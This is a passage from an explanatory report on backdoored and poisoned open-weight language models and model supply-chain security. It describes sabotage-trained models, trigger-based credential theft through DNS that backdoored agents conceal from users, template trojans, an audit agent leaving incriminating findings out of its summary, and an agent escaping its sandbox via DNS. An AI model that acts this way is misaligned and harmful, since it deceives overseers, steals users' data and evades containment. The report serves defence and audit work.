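Reese and colleagues conclude that the size and subtlety of large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible. TrojAI did not cover models above 7 billion parameters. Microsoft's scanner, published less than two weeks after the programme's final report, handled models twice that size. Their conclusion therefore looks too pessimistic for triggers that are fixed phrases, but not for triggers that depend on a topic or situation.

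### Audits by people and AI agents

An auditor can also look for misbehaviour directly by putting a model into many realistic situations. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether Anthropic's audits would detect a model working against the company. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and added two benign versions for comparison. An AI agent ran the tests and produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who did not know which models were which then had two hours to study the results.

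The researcher classified all five models correctly, estimating the chance of sabotage at above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for each benign model. Coin tosses would get all five right once in 32 attempts on average, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But five models are too few to show how often such an audit would miss a saboteur or wrongly flag a benign model.

Working alone, the agent exposed only one of the three saboteur models. It had recorded incriminating behaviour by the other two but left it out of its summary. Their average scores for worrying behaviour were similar to those of the benign models, which also misbehaved in minor ways. The researcher identified these two by reading the individual transcripts with the highest scores.

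This audit is weak evidence about hidden triggers. The saboteurs misbehaved while doing Anthropic's work, which Anthropic's auditors would naturally test, and sometimes in unrelated programming tasks. Nobody had trained them to conceal the sabotage. If it had depended on a phrase that occurs in one prompt in a million, 2,100 random tests would have had about a 0.2 per cent chance of including that phrase. Treutlein and colleagues also warn that a model might behave well because it recognises an audit, and that sabotage resembling honest mistakes would be much harder to spot.

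### What the undetectability theorem proves

Some backdoors are provably undetectable by any practical test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a dishonest company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key, and anyone who has the key can change the classifier's decision by altering an application very slightly.

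The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored classifier h̃ from an honestly trained classifier h:

|Pr[D(h̃) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1]| ≤ ε

Here D is any test that runs in feasible time and outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor. ε is negligible, meaning it shrinks extremely fast as the key gets longer. The theorem's scope depends on what D can examine.

If D can only send inputs and see outputs, the theorem covers any classifier. It assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. Cryptographers generally believe such functions exist, though nobody has proved it. The company adds a check for a digital signature to the model, and only someone with the key can produce a valid signature. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model's output differs from the original's,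 so increasing the number of prompts from three million to three billion would not help.

If D can also read all the weights, the proof covers only two simple kinds of network with a single hidden layer. In one of them, known as random Fourier features, the classifier is

h(x) = sign(Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)))

Training adjusts only the weights wᵢ and leaves the random numbers gᵢ fixed. The dishonest company picks gᵢ that look random but contain the backdoor. Detecting the backdoor would require solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are too hard. The proof for the other kind of network relies instead on the assumption that finding a faint pattern in noisy data is too hard.

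None of this shows that backdoors made by ordinary fine-tuning are undetectable. Fine-tuning uses gradient descent to adjust weights throughout a large network, and the proof about readable weights does not cover that. The proof about inputs and outputs does apply to large models, but only to backdoors that use a special signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide from someone who examines the weights. They also think data poisoning would probably not produce a backdoor that is undetectable in their sense, because earlier researchers had found statistical traces of such poisoning.

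*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that poisoned data can plant a backdoor only if a model can learn to recognise its trigger from labelled examples. Let V(x) be 1 if the input x contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. An attacker who poisons data teaches the model V through labelled examples, so the training procedure is a way of learning V. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and get a model that recognises the trigger equally well.

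Kaneko tested this with secret rules about lists of numbers. On Qwen2.5-7B, the attacker and defender both reached 91 per cent accuracy with a simple rule and 10,000 examples of the trigger. With a rule based on a cryptographic problem, the attacker scored 51 per cent and the defender 48 per cent, about the same as guessing.

The insurer, however, has no labelled examples, and Kaneko's theorem applies to a defender who has them. The theorem doesn't establish whether a given model contains a backdoor. An existing search method that Kaneko used to collect examples from the backdoored model itself worked well for triggers made of one or two strings but usually failed for triggers made of ten. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who edit weights directly, as a dishonest fine-tuner could. Kaneko cites a 2024 construction that puts cryptography into the weights of a transformer, the type of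 network used in most language models.

The 2022 theorem therefore matters most for the claim that a model has no backdoor. If one-way functions exist, nobody can rule out backdoors for every model by sending prompts alone. Access to the weights may reveal many backdoors that prompts would miss, but no known method is guaranteed to find all of them in a large language model.

### With and without the weights

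A deployer who has downloaded a model can try every method described here. A customer who uses a closed model through its developer's online service can usually do little more than send prompts and read the replies.

| Check | Deployer with the weights | Customer of a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Test prompts | Yes, on a copy that stays the same | Yes, but the developer may change the model |
| Microsoft's scanner | Yes | No |
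| Reading activations | Yes | No |
| Comparing activations with a reference model | Yes | No |
| Audit with AI agents | Yes | Yes, but usually without access to the model's internal activity |
| Inspecting the training data | Only if the supplier releases it | Only if the developer releases it |

The closed model's developer has the training data and records, so it can run all of these checks. Anthropic's audit is an example of what a developer can do before release. The customer has to rely on the developer's account of the results and can't confirm that the model it uses today is the one that passed the checks, whereas the insurer can keep the exact file it tested.

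## What signatures and records of origin can establish

The insurer can keep the exact file it tested, but testing won't show whether the publisher released that file, who the publisher was or how the model was trained. Digital signatures and records of origin can help answer these questions. A signed, well-documented model isn't necessarily safe, though, so it helps to distinguish four properties. Integrity means the file is exactly the one its publisher released. Authorship means the publisher is who the insurer thinks it is. A true account means the publisher's statements about the data, the starting checkpoint and the training are correct. Good behaviour means the model does its job and has no backdoor.

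A model can have the other three properties without behaving well. If a stranger plants a backdoor before uploading a model, the insurer can download an exact copy, backdoor included. If a dishonest employee of the consultancy adds 250 poisoned letters to the training data, the finished model still comes from the consultancy. If the consultancy unknowingly trains on a public dataset that its author poisoned, it can report the dataset and every training setting correctly and still deliver a backdoored model.

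### From hashes to signatures

To sign a model, the publisher first hashes every file. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 256 bits, and changing a single weight changes about half of them. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. The publisher puts the file names and hashes in a list, M, and signs it:

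σ = Sign(k_private, M)

Only someone with the private key can produce the signature σ, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. After downloading the model, the insurer checks that

Verify(k_public, M, σ) = valid

and then hashes its own copies of the files and compares the results with M. A mismatch means that a file differs from the signed one, even if only by one bit. At a gigabyte per second, hashing the 54 gigabytes of Qwen3.8-27B takes less than a minute.

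The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has standardized this procedure as OpenSSF Model Signing. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that one signature can cover the weights, configuration files, tokenizer and datasets together. A signature on the weights alone would not reveal changes to a chat template stored in a separate file.

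The insurer also needs a reason to believe that a public key belongs to Alibaba. The standard accepts company certificates, bare keys and Sigstore, a system that issues a short-lived certificate for an account the publisher already has and records each signature in a public log. A publisher that watches the log can notice signatures it didn't make. Otherwise, a stolen key is hard to detect. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), which covers a related standard for encrypted weights, notes that a valid signature doesn't show whether the key was authorised or stolen.

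### Who signs models

NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue to the OpenSSF standard since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs its Granite models with tools from the same project. The signed Granite 4.0 models came out in October 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI*). Red Hat also distributes Granite in signed packages, but its customers check them with a different Sigstore tool.

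OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a Google prototype for signing models on its hub, Kaggle, without extra work for uploaders. The hub signs each model during upload, using the uploader's account as the identity, and shows visitors whether the signature is valid. A valid signature shows that the file hasn't changed since it was signed, but not that the uploaded file is the one that came out of training. OpenSSF had pointed out this gap when it released the signing software.

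Nobody seems to have published a count of signed models for 2026. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) looked at a different kind of signature and found signed changes in only 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face repositories, or 0.21 per cent.

Even if every developer signed their models, many users would get little benefit, because they download repackaged copies. Alibaba's signature on the 54-gigabyte original can't validate somebody else's 14-gigabyte compressed version, because compression changes the file's hash. The repackager can sign that version, but the signature establishes only that it came from the repackager. According to Fogel and colleagues, Hugging Face had 1.8 million files in the compressed GGUF format in April 2026, but they contained only 3,130 different chat templates. A hub could therefore hash the known templates and have somebody read each new one, which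 is far more manageable than checking the weights.

### What an integrity check catches

An attacker can change a model's behaviour by altering a very small part of it. *BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the group that studied chat templates, shows this using a recent design in which a model looks up learned values in a large memory table. A small set of other parameters controls how those values enter the rest of the calculation. In Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the researchers changed only these control parameters, 32.8 million out of about 176 billion, or 0.019 per cent.

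Researchers trained two versions of a model to give harmful answers when a trigger appeared. On a set of 115 harmful requests, the first version gave harmful answers 47.8 per cent of the time with the trigger and 0.9 per cent without it. The unmodified model's rate with the trigger was 3.5 per cent. The second version, tested on another set of 50 requests, gave harmful answers 64 per cent of the time with the trigger and never without it. It also answered 84 of 100 simple factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original, so an ordinary test of ability would have given little warning.

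The researchers' integrity check compares every file with a signed list of hashes. It accepted the original model and rejected the altered one. A check limited to the main network or the memory table would have accepted the altered model, because the attack left both unchanged.

A hash comparison catches a change of one bit as reliably as a change of a billion weights, but it doesn't show which changes matter. The program would also accept a model that was already malicious when its publisher signed it. As Fogel and colleagues acknowledge, it can't detect a compromised signing system or changes made in the computer's memory after the check.

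In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance on open-weight models that advises organisations to "establish provenance before behavior". According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the companies argue that behavioural testing can establish only how a file behaves, never what it is. They recommend using signatures to confirm that the received file matches the published one, and recording the integrity of any unsigned model as an open risk.

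This order makes sense because a test result applies only to the file that was tested. If the insurer reads a good safety report on Qwen3.8-27B and then installs a tampered copy, the report doesn't cover that copy. The later tests are still just as necessary, and the two companies have continued to work on those too. In December, NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tests and repair tools developed with Microsoft and others, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026).

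### Lists of a model's components

A signature identifies a file but does not describe what went into it. An AI bill of materials lists those components in machine-readable form, including the base model, datasets, software and licences. A program can produce one in moments from a model's public page, but the list can then contain only what the publisher wrote there.

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated such lists for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The generating program scored every list out of 100:

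score = P · Σᵢ Wᵢ · (fields filled in category i / all fields in category i)

Wᵢ is the number of points for each of five categories, and P is a penalty for missing important fields. The average score was 54, and the lowest was 46.6. These scores make the models look better documented than they are, because 20 of the points are for basics such as format and serial number, which every list had. Only 38,542 models, or 39 per cent, named any training dataset, and only 211 had a meaningful description.

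The score counts filled fields and doesn't check whether the entries are true. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) warns that an uploader can falsify a model card or strip out its metadata. Cisco's toolkit can test a claim about a model's origin without relying on the uploader, by comparing the model's weights with those of another. The comparison includes the geometric relations between the numbers that represent different tokens. These relations differ between models trained separately and survive fine-tuning, so the toolkit can show that a supposedly original model was copied from another.

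This comparison helps to establish a model's ancestry, but a backdoored fine-tune of Qwen is still a descendant of Qwen. It would probably also have failed to reveal that an agent had replaced its assigned base model with the instruction-tuned version, since both belong to the same family.

### Signed records of training

A component list shows what is in a model, while a build attestation is a signed record of how the model was made. The best-known scheme for ordinary software is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) explains that a SLSA record identifies the finished file, the system that built it, the instructions and settings, and the other files that went into it. A companion framework, in-toto, provides a format for signed statements about individual steps.

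*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) adapts the idea to model training. The record it proposes includes the versions and hashes of the datasets, how the trainer sampled from them, the training code, the software environment, the settings and random seeds, the hardware, the times and logs of the run, and the hashes of the resulting files. The signer ties the record to the exact model file, so nobody can attach a good record to a different model.

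Hashing and signing this information takes few resources. Keeping the datasets and checkpoints takes more, but without them the hashes are of little use to an investigator, because a hash can confirm that a dataset is the right one but can't be used to recover a deleted one.

The larger weakness is that the signer can lie or leave things out. Kainan and Hershman (2026) state in *Agentic process evidence* that a valid signature shows that a particular signer produced the statement, not that it is true or complete. A dishonest fine-tuner could sign a record that lists 5,000 clean letters and omits 50 poisoned ones.

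One remedy is to have a separate system make the record. *Sentry* (2025) describes Atlas, a research framework that runs its recording program in a protected area of the processor, where the person running the training can't easily change it. The customer then has to trust the hardware and the recorder instead of the trainer's word. Most of this work for models is still at the research stage. For example, Fogel and colleagues note that open-weight models have no equivalent of SLSA for their chat templates.

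### Proving that a dataset produced a checkpoint

A customer who doesn't trust the trainer's records wants proof that the stated data alone produced the model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls any method for convincing someone which data produced a set of weights a "Proof-of-Training-Data".

An earlier method, proof of learning, relies on repeating parts of the training. The trainer saves a series of checkpoints W₀, W₁, …, W_T, along with a note of which examples came between them. A checker starts from Wᵢ, trains on the stated examples to get W′ᵢ₊₁, and accepts the step if

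‖W′ᵢ₊₁ − Wᵢ₊₁‖ ≤ ε

where ε is a small tolerance. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out two difficulties. Checking every step means repeating the whole training run, and even that proves little if the trainer secretly prepared the starting checkpoint W₀ on other data. A trainer may also be able to forge the series. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) describes forgeries that reach the same final model through different examples, so that the model appears both to have trained on certain data and not to have done so.

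Checking only some of the steps takes less computing but can miss a small amount of poison. If k steps are false and the checker repeats a random share r of all steps, the chance of catching at least one false step is 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ, the same formula as for random test prompts. If a trainer spreads 250 undeclared examples over 250 steps, repeating 1 per cent of the steps gives a 92 per cent chance of catching at least one. If the trainer packs them into eight steps of about 32 examples each, the chance falls to 8 per cent, and the checker would have to repeat about 31 per cent of the run to raise it to 95 per cent.

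Choi and colleagues reduce the work of checking by using the fact that a model briefly fits examples unusually well just after training on them. A checker can look for this effect in the saved checkpoints to see whether the trainer used a given example at the stated time. Their procedures caught all the attacks then known from research on proof of learning. But Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, object that finding traces of the declared data doesn't rule out undeclared poisoned data.

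Liu and Sharma's system records a fingerprint of the weights and data at every step and signs the records as a chain. It repeats randomly chosen steps during training, so the customer doesn't have to repeat the run. The fingerprint is designed so that a trainer can't hide a false update by changing only a few weights. On a model with 2 billion parameters, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

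That is practical for real use, but the researchers haven't tested a larger model, and the insurer's is more than ten times the size. The fast version also assumes that the trainer can't take apart or imitate a disguised program that runs alongside the training and signs the records. The researchers call this an engineering assumption, and it gives weaker protection than a mathematical proof would.

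Zero-knowledge proofs offer stronger guarantees, letting a trainer prove that a calculation was correct without revealing the data. However, one such method that Liu and Sharma cite takes up to a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, each update of a 27-billion-parameter model could take 45 minutes, and 1,000 updates could take a month. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes such proofs of training as prototypes.

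Faster proofs wouldn't remove the need to check the data, because even a perfect proof shows only that a model was trained on a particular dataset, which could be poisoned. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), itself a paper on zero-knowledge proofs, calls verified training "hollow" without credible claims about the data.

### When the pipeline chooses its own inputs

Records of origin are harder to keep when no person decides what goes into the model. Suppose an insurer tells an automated fine-tuning agent to produce a model that drafts good claims letters. The agent downloads a third party's variant of Qwen3.8-27B, picks two public datasets and has a teacher model write 3,000 more letters. It trains 20 versions and delivers the best one, which the insurer signs. The signature is valid, even though nobody at the insurer knows where the model came from.

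Eight months later, the staff discover that the model wrongly rejects claims mentioning one garage. Now that they know the trigger, they can trace the fault by testing the garage's name on the starting checkpoint and on every version that led to the final one. If the fault first appears in the fifth version, they look at the data the agent added then, and retrain without each source in turn. They should also repeat the run from Alibaba's original checkpoint, because the checkpoint the agent chose could contain a dormant backdoor that the tests missed.

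They can do this only if the log is detailed enough:

| What the log must contain | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|
| The source, hash and a stored copy of every file in the starting checkpoint | Test it with the trigger |
| The source, hash and a stored copy of each dataset, with the agent's reason for choosing it | Search the data, even if the publisher has since deleted it |
| The teacher model's exact version, prompts, tool results and answers | See whether the teacher, or something it read, introduced the fault |
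| The origin of each training example, and any filtering or rewriting | Remove one source and retrain |
| The parent checkpoint, order of examples, random seeds, code, settings and software for each run | Repeat the run |
| Every intermediate checkpoint | Find where the fault first appeared |
| The agent's own model, instructions, tool calls and the web pages it read | See whether hidden instructions steered its choices |
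| Any merging or compression, the final hashes, and who approved the release | Connect the log to the model in use |

Storage is a manageable expense. Twenty full checkpoints of this model take up about 1.1 terabytes. If the agent trains adapters at less than 1 per cent of the model's size, all twenty fit in about 11 gigabytes. A teacher model that runs on another company's servers is a bigger problem, because the insurer can't hash or keep it. The insurer can only save the model's answers and the version name the company reports.

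Kainan and Hershman, of the security company JFrog, have designed a log of this kind for agents that write software. It has separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered, and it names an accountable person. A signed statement links the logs to the finished code by their hashes. The same design could link the logs to a checkpoint, but the paper doesn't report any version in use.

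The agent shouldn't be able to write or edit its own log. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review of the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which found faked tool calls in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. They suggest recording an agent's requests as they pass through a separate program, and storing the logs where the agent can't reach them. A recorder that hashes every download would reveal a substituted checkpoint even if the agent didn't report it. Signing the log makes later edits detectable but doesn't stop anyone from deleting it, so the insurer would also have to refuse any model that arrives without a log.

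### Thompson's compiler and the compromised teacher

In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described a backdoor that survives a complete inspection of the source code. It relied on a compiler, a program that turns source code into software a computer can run. Thompson's compiler recognised the Unix login program and added a secret password to it. It also recognised its own source code, and added both tricks to any new compiler it built. Thompson could then delete the tricks from the compiler's source code. Anyone who read that code would find nothing wrong, but compiling it with the existing compiler would produce another compromised one.

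Suppose the insurer's teacher model has a hidden preference for one garage, which its developer doesn't know about. The developer signs the teacher, and the pipeline hashes the letters the teacher writes. A flawless proof shows that the pipeline produced the new model from those letters and Alibaba's original checkpoint, and the insurer signs the result. Every signature is valid and every record is true, but the new model favours the garage because it learned the preference from the letters. Reading the letters might reveal the bias, but the experiments on subliminal learning suggest that it wouldn't always.

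The comparison with Thompson's compiler is imperfect because the compiler copied its tricks exactly each time, while a model trained on another model's output may not pick up its traits. If, for illustration, a backdoor had a 70 per cent chance of passing from each model to the next, its chance of surviving five such steps would be 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. The subliminal learning experiments described earlier followed traits through only one step.

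Programmers also have a defence that model developers lack. David A. Wheeler proposed in 2005 that a suspicious user compile the compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, use the result to compile the source again, and compare the output with the suspect compiler bit by bit. The insurer could have a second, unrelated teacher write the letters, but two honest teachers would write different letters and produce different weights, so the insurer could compare only how the two models behave. That comparison again depends on trying the right inputs.

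Good records become more useful once someone discovers that the teacher model is compromised, because its developer can use them to look for every model that learned from it. Maruseac (2025) describes a plan to combine signatures, model cards, SLSA records and component lists so that users can search for models trained on a poisoned dataset. On Hugging Face, such a search would miss many of these models, since six in ten of the models Erfan and colleagues examined have no dataset listed.

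## How far an organisation can trust a downloaded model

Good records help the insurer after something has gone wrong, but it has to decide beforehand whether to use the stranger's version of Qwen3.8-27B at all. The argument against trusting the file has four premises:

1. Making a backdoored variant is cheap.
2. Testing cannot exclude a hidden trigger.
3. The insurer's own fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor.
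4. A signature shows who published a file, not how the model behaves.

If all four are true, nothing the insurer can do to the file will prove that the model is safe. The insurer then has to base its trust on who published the model and on limits to what the model may do.

The premises establish that a backdoor is possible, which is different from likely. A rough formula separates the parts of the risk:

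expected harm = P(B) · P(T | B) · H

B is the event that the model has a backdoor, T is the event that the backdoor's trigger comes up in use, and H is the damage the model can do when that happens. Choosing a well-known publisher probably lowers P(B), though nobody can say by how much. The insurer has far more control over H, because it decides which files, tools and network addresses the model can reach. For example, a backdoor designed to steal passwords does no damage if the model has no access to passwords.

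### Getting the model chosen

Critics of the first premise can point out that making the model is the easy part of the attack, because somebody still has to choose it and set off the trigger. A criminal who wants passwords also has simpler options, such as ordinary malware, which needs no training data and works as soon as the victim runs it.

An attack in May 2026 supports both sides. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, describes how someone copied the model card of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, uploaded it under a similar name and added a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks the numbers were almost certainly inflated, because 657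 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names that followed one of two automatic patterns. So attackers can fake the popularity that many downloaders rely on. But this attacker spread ordinary malware and did not need to tamper with any weights.

The first premise therefore matters most for attackers who have a reason to alter the weights rather than put malware in the files. Someone who wants to influence claims from one garage for years would gain little from a password stealer. A dishonest employee at the insurer's consultancy doesn't need the model to be popular, because the insurer has already chosen the supplier. For a company that nobody is targeting, malicious files are a more likely danger than altered weights.

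### What has turned up on public hubs

Documented attacks go back several years. In 2024 the security company JFrog found about 100 Hugging Face models with hidden actions, according to Ferra.ru's *Hugging Face*. Most looked like harmless proofs of concept, but JFrog judged ten to be malicious. JFrog's later count of 400, which Verma and Patel cite, also refers to malicious code. heise online's *Hugging Face* and Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describe other attacks, in which loading a pickle-based model file ran an attacker's commands.

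The hub's scanners catch some of these files and miss others. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* describes a repository from March 2026 that contained no real weights, only a 10-kilobyte file that gave an attacker remote control of any computer that loaded it. The repository had been online for three days and had been downloaded 108 times. Every scanner on Hugging Face had either passed the file or not finished checking it. Researchers at the security company F5, quoted by Help Net Security, warn against treating a hub's scans as a guarantee of safety. The Next Web (2026) documents attacks that Hugging Face's partnerships with security firms did not prevent.

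Hubs also remove harmful material after someone reports it, but attackers can plan for the removal. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that JFrog found 3,501 Hugging Face pages that led visitors to malware. Hugging Face disabled them, but the attackers worked in waves and seemed to expect each batch to last only a few days.

The incident closest to a backdoored model came to light in November 2026. According to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), from the technology site iXBT, the security researcher Düzgün checked 3.27 million public repositories and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. In the campaign Düzgün studied most closely, an altered chat template made the model begin every reply with a command. The command installed a trojan stored in the same file as the weights,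 and only users who ran the command were infected.

Three of the five models targeted AI agents. 黃 explains in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* that certain words in a user's message triggered an instruction in the template for the agent to download and run a script. This hidden, triggered behaviour was published to attack real users, but it was in readable text, not in the weights. 黃 also reports that the attackers first published clean models, waited for people to download them, then changed the templates on 26 November. A deployer who had kept an earlier copy would not have received the change.

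Ten months earlier, this kind of attack had existed only in research. In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson, who works for the software company Splunk, surveyed about 156,000 models in the compressed GGUF format as of January 2026. Hodgkinson narrowed their templates down to roughly 50 worth reading, found nothing malicious and called template poisoning "plausible but currently unexploited".

There is no confirmed case of someone secretly planting a backdoor in a public model's weights and using it against real victims. Backdoored weights are publicly available, but researchers have disclosed the backdoors. One example is the model in *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, which treats every email from its author's domain as trustworthy. Mada writes that such backdoors have already appeared in the wild, but Mada's example, PoisonGPT, was also a demonstration.

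The lack of cases is fairly good evidence that attacks of this kind aren't yet causing large, visible losses, but only weak evidence against losses that are harder to notice. Malware leaves files and network connections that investigators can recognise, while a victim of a biased model may attribute the bad decisions to ordinary error.

### Tests, retraining and signatures

One objection to the second premise is that companies use ordinary software even though nobody can prove that it is free of backdoors either. Microsoft's scanner may be good enough against an attacker who copies a known method, but probably not against one whose trigger is a topic or situation. Companies also restrict what ordinary software can do, so the comparison is a good reason to restrict models too.

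One objection to the third premise is that clean fine-tuning often weakens a backdoor and sometimes removes it. But a deployer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether its own fine-tuning removed the backdoor.

The objection to the fourth premise is more persuasive. A signature identifies the publisher, and a publisher such as Alibaba or IBM would suffer badly if customers caught it planting a backdoor. Knowing the publisher is therefore some evidence of how the model behaves, which is why the conclusion recommends relying on the publisher. But this helps only when the publisher has a reputation to lose. The accounts behind the five malicious models in November were new, and a valid signature would have shown only that the files came from those accounts. A reputable developer can also train on poisoned data without knowing it.

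A final objection is that the argument applies equally to closed models. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* points out that commercial models also demand a lot of trust and offer little visibility. Chaos Labs says that users get no guarantee about behaviour from either kind. This is right, so the argument gives no general reason to prefer closed models. In practice, the two differ in how many parties the user has to trust. A closed model usually comes from one known company, while a stranger's fine-tune adds somebody unknown to the original developer. But the owner of a downloaded copy can freeze it and examine it. Limits on what a model may do make sense for both.

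### When the model can act

A model that just writes text can do harm only if a person or program acts on that text. An agent's tool call takes effect as soon as the agent program runs it, and the effect may be irreversible. Pallakonda and colleagues describe how users tend to check each call at first, then switch to automatic approval and read only the agent's summary.

In the experiments, the agent's summary was useless as a check. Six versions of the backdoored agent stole credentials on at least 99.6 per cent of triggered requests, and in the main test none of the replies mentioned the theft. When the researchers showed the original model the same theft in a conversation, it mentioned the upload more than 90 per cent of the time. The training had therefore taught the agent not to mention the theft. In 95 to 97 per cent of cases, the agent also made the call the user had asked for alongside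 the theft.

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, which Zhang and Pei published at the computational linguistics conference ACL 2026, studied agents that remember their users. The researchers backdoored three open-weight models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, that acted as assistants for video streamers, carers of people with Alzheimer's disease, and students. When a question contained the trigger words, the agent looked up what it had stored about the user and sent it to the attacker's server in what looked like a web search. In tests with invented personal data, this worked 94.3 to 98.8 per cent of the time, depending on the model, the subject and the number of trigger words.

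None of the tested defences stopped the leak. Seven ranking models and two filtering programs, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, examined the text that searches returned, but the stolen data was in the outgoing requests. The filters blocked some of the attacker's replies, which tried to steer users into revealing more. Blunt instructions got through the ranking and NeMo Guardrails 40 per cent of the time, and through the ranking and LLM Guard 27 per cent of the time. Instructions disguised as ordinary information got through 87 and 81 per cent of the time, respectively.

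Zhang and Pei also calculated how many of the ten items in a profile an attacker could learn over five turns. They estimated about 7.8 if the user always cooperated, and 0.8 if the user stayed engaged, with the trigger still present, only a quarter of the time. These estimates were not tested by measurement, and they are rough, since the formula in the paper gives 5 to 6 items in the first case.

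They recommend restricting outgoing requests to approved addresses, checking those requests for stored personal data, and not letting one agent both read private memory and contact arbitrary servers. They tested none of these measures.

### A model that steals as soon as it has a shell

In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, JFrog researchers Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) tested network controls directly. They trained an adapter for Qwen3-8B in about three hours on one Apple computer. The trigger was access to a shell tool, which lets an agent run commands on a computer. On the first turn of a conversation, the model read a secret from the environment where its commands ran, sent it out and then answered the user's question normally.

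The secret left through DNS, the system that converts names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Companies often run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks most network traffic. Many sandboxes still allow name lookups because most software needs them. A lookup for a name under the attacker's domain eventually reaches a server the attacker controls, so the name can carry stolen data.

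The researchers tested the altered model with five tool-calling formats in each of nine sandbox conditions, and it behaved as designed in all 45 combinations. It attempted the theft in the 25 where the secret could get out, failed quietly in the 15 where something was missing, such as the network or the secret, and did nothing in the five without a shell. The original Qwen model never attempted the theft in 24 comparison tests. In a small test of ordinary questions and programming tasks, the altered model got 12 out of 12 right and the original got 11.

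That is strong evidence about this adapter, but the tests covered only one model, one agent program and six opening messages. The attack also needs an agent program that runs commands without confirmation. Testing the model as a chatbot would reveal nothing wrong, but anyone who gave it a shell in an isolated test would catch the attack by reading the first command. A deployer should therefore test a model with the same tools it will have in use.

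### Which controls worked

| Control | Tested by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering the model not to run commands | Haryati and Zychlinski | Failed in 20 of 20 trials |
| Firewall that allows only DNS | Haryati and Zychlinski | Failed with 5 of 6 tool formats |
| DNS restricted to approved names | Haryati and Zychlinski | Nothing reached the attacker |
| No network | Haryati and Zychlinski | Nothing left the sandbox |
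| No secret in the environment | Haryati and Zychlinski | Nothing to steal |
| No shell tool | Haryati and Zychlinski | The attack never started |
| Filters on search results | *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* | Did not stop the leak |
| Monitor that checks every tool call | Pallakonda and colleagues | Caught every theft, with 1.73% false alarms |

The controls that worked don't depend on the model's cooperation. A backdoored model can ignore an instruction in the prompt, and asking it afterwards what it did doesn't help either. In ten trials, Haryati and Zychlinski asked their model what it had run, and it never disclosed the theft.

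When the researchers restricted DNS, the company's own log kept a record of the refused lookups, which showed that something had tried to send data out. Somebody has to read that log or set up an alert. The researchers also suggest planting fake credentials that nobody has a reason to use, so that any attempt to log in with them reveals a theft.

Pallakonda and colleagues' monitor used a small, fast classifier to pick out suspicious calls and a larger model to judge whether the user's request justified them. It detected 100 per cent of the malicious calls in the test, but these were all the same command in different conversations, so the result is weak evidence that it would catch other attacks. It would also raise about 35 false alarms a day for an agent that makes 2,000 legitimate calls a day.

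DNS is a weak point for closed models too. Haryati and Zychlinski cite reports that data could leave the sandboxes of ChatGPT and an Amazon service through DNS. In a third case, an OpenAI research agent that nobody had trained to misbehave found the same route to the internet on its own. OpenAI then blocked the route and restricted DNS to approved names.

Restricting a model's tools and network access does not prevent harm caused by its answers. For example, a model can wrongly reject claims from one garage without using a shell or sending any data out. Approved connections can also be dangerous, since an agent allowed to email anyone can email an attacker.

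### What guidance and law ask

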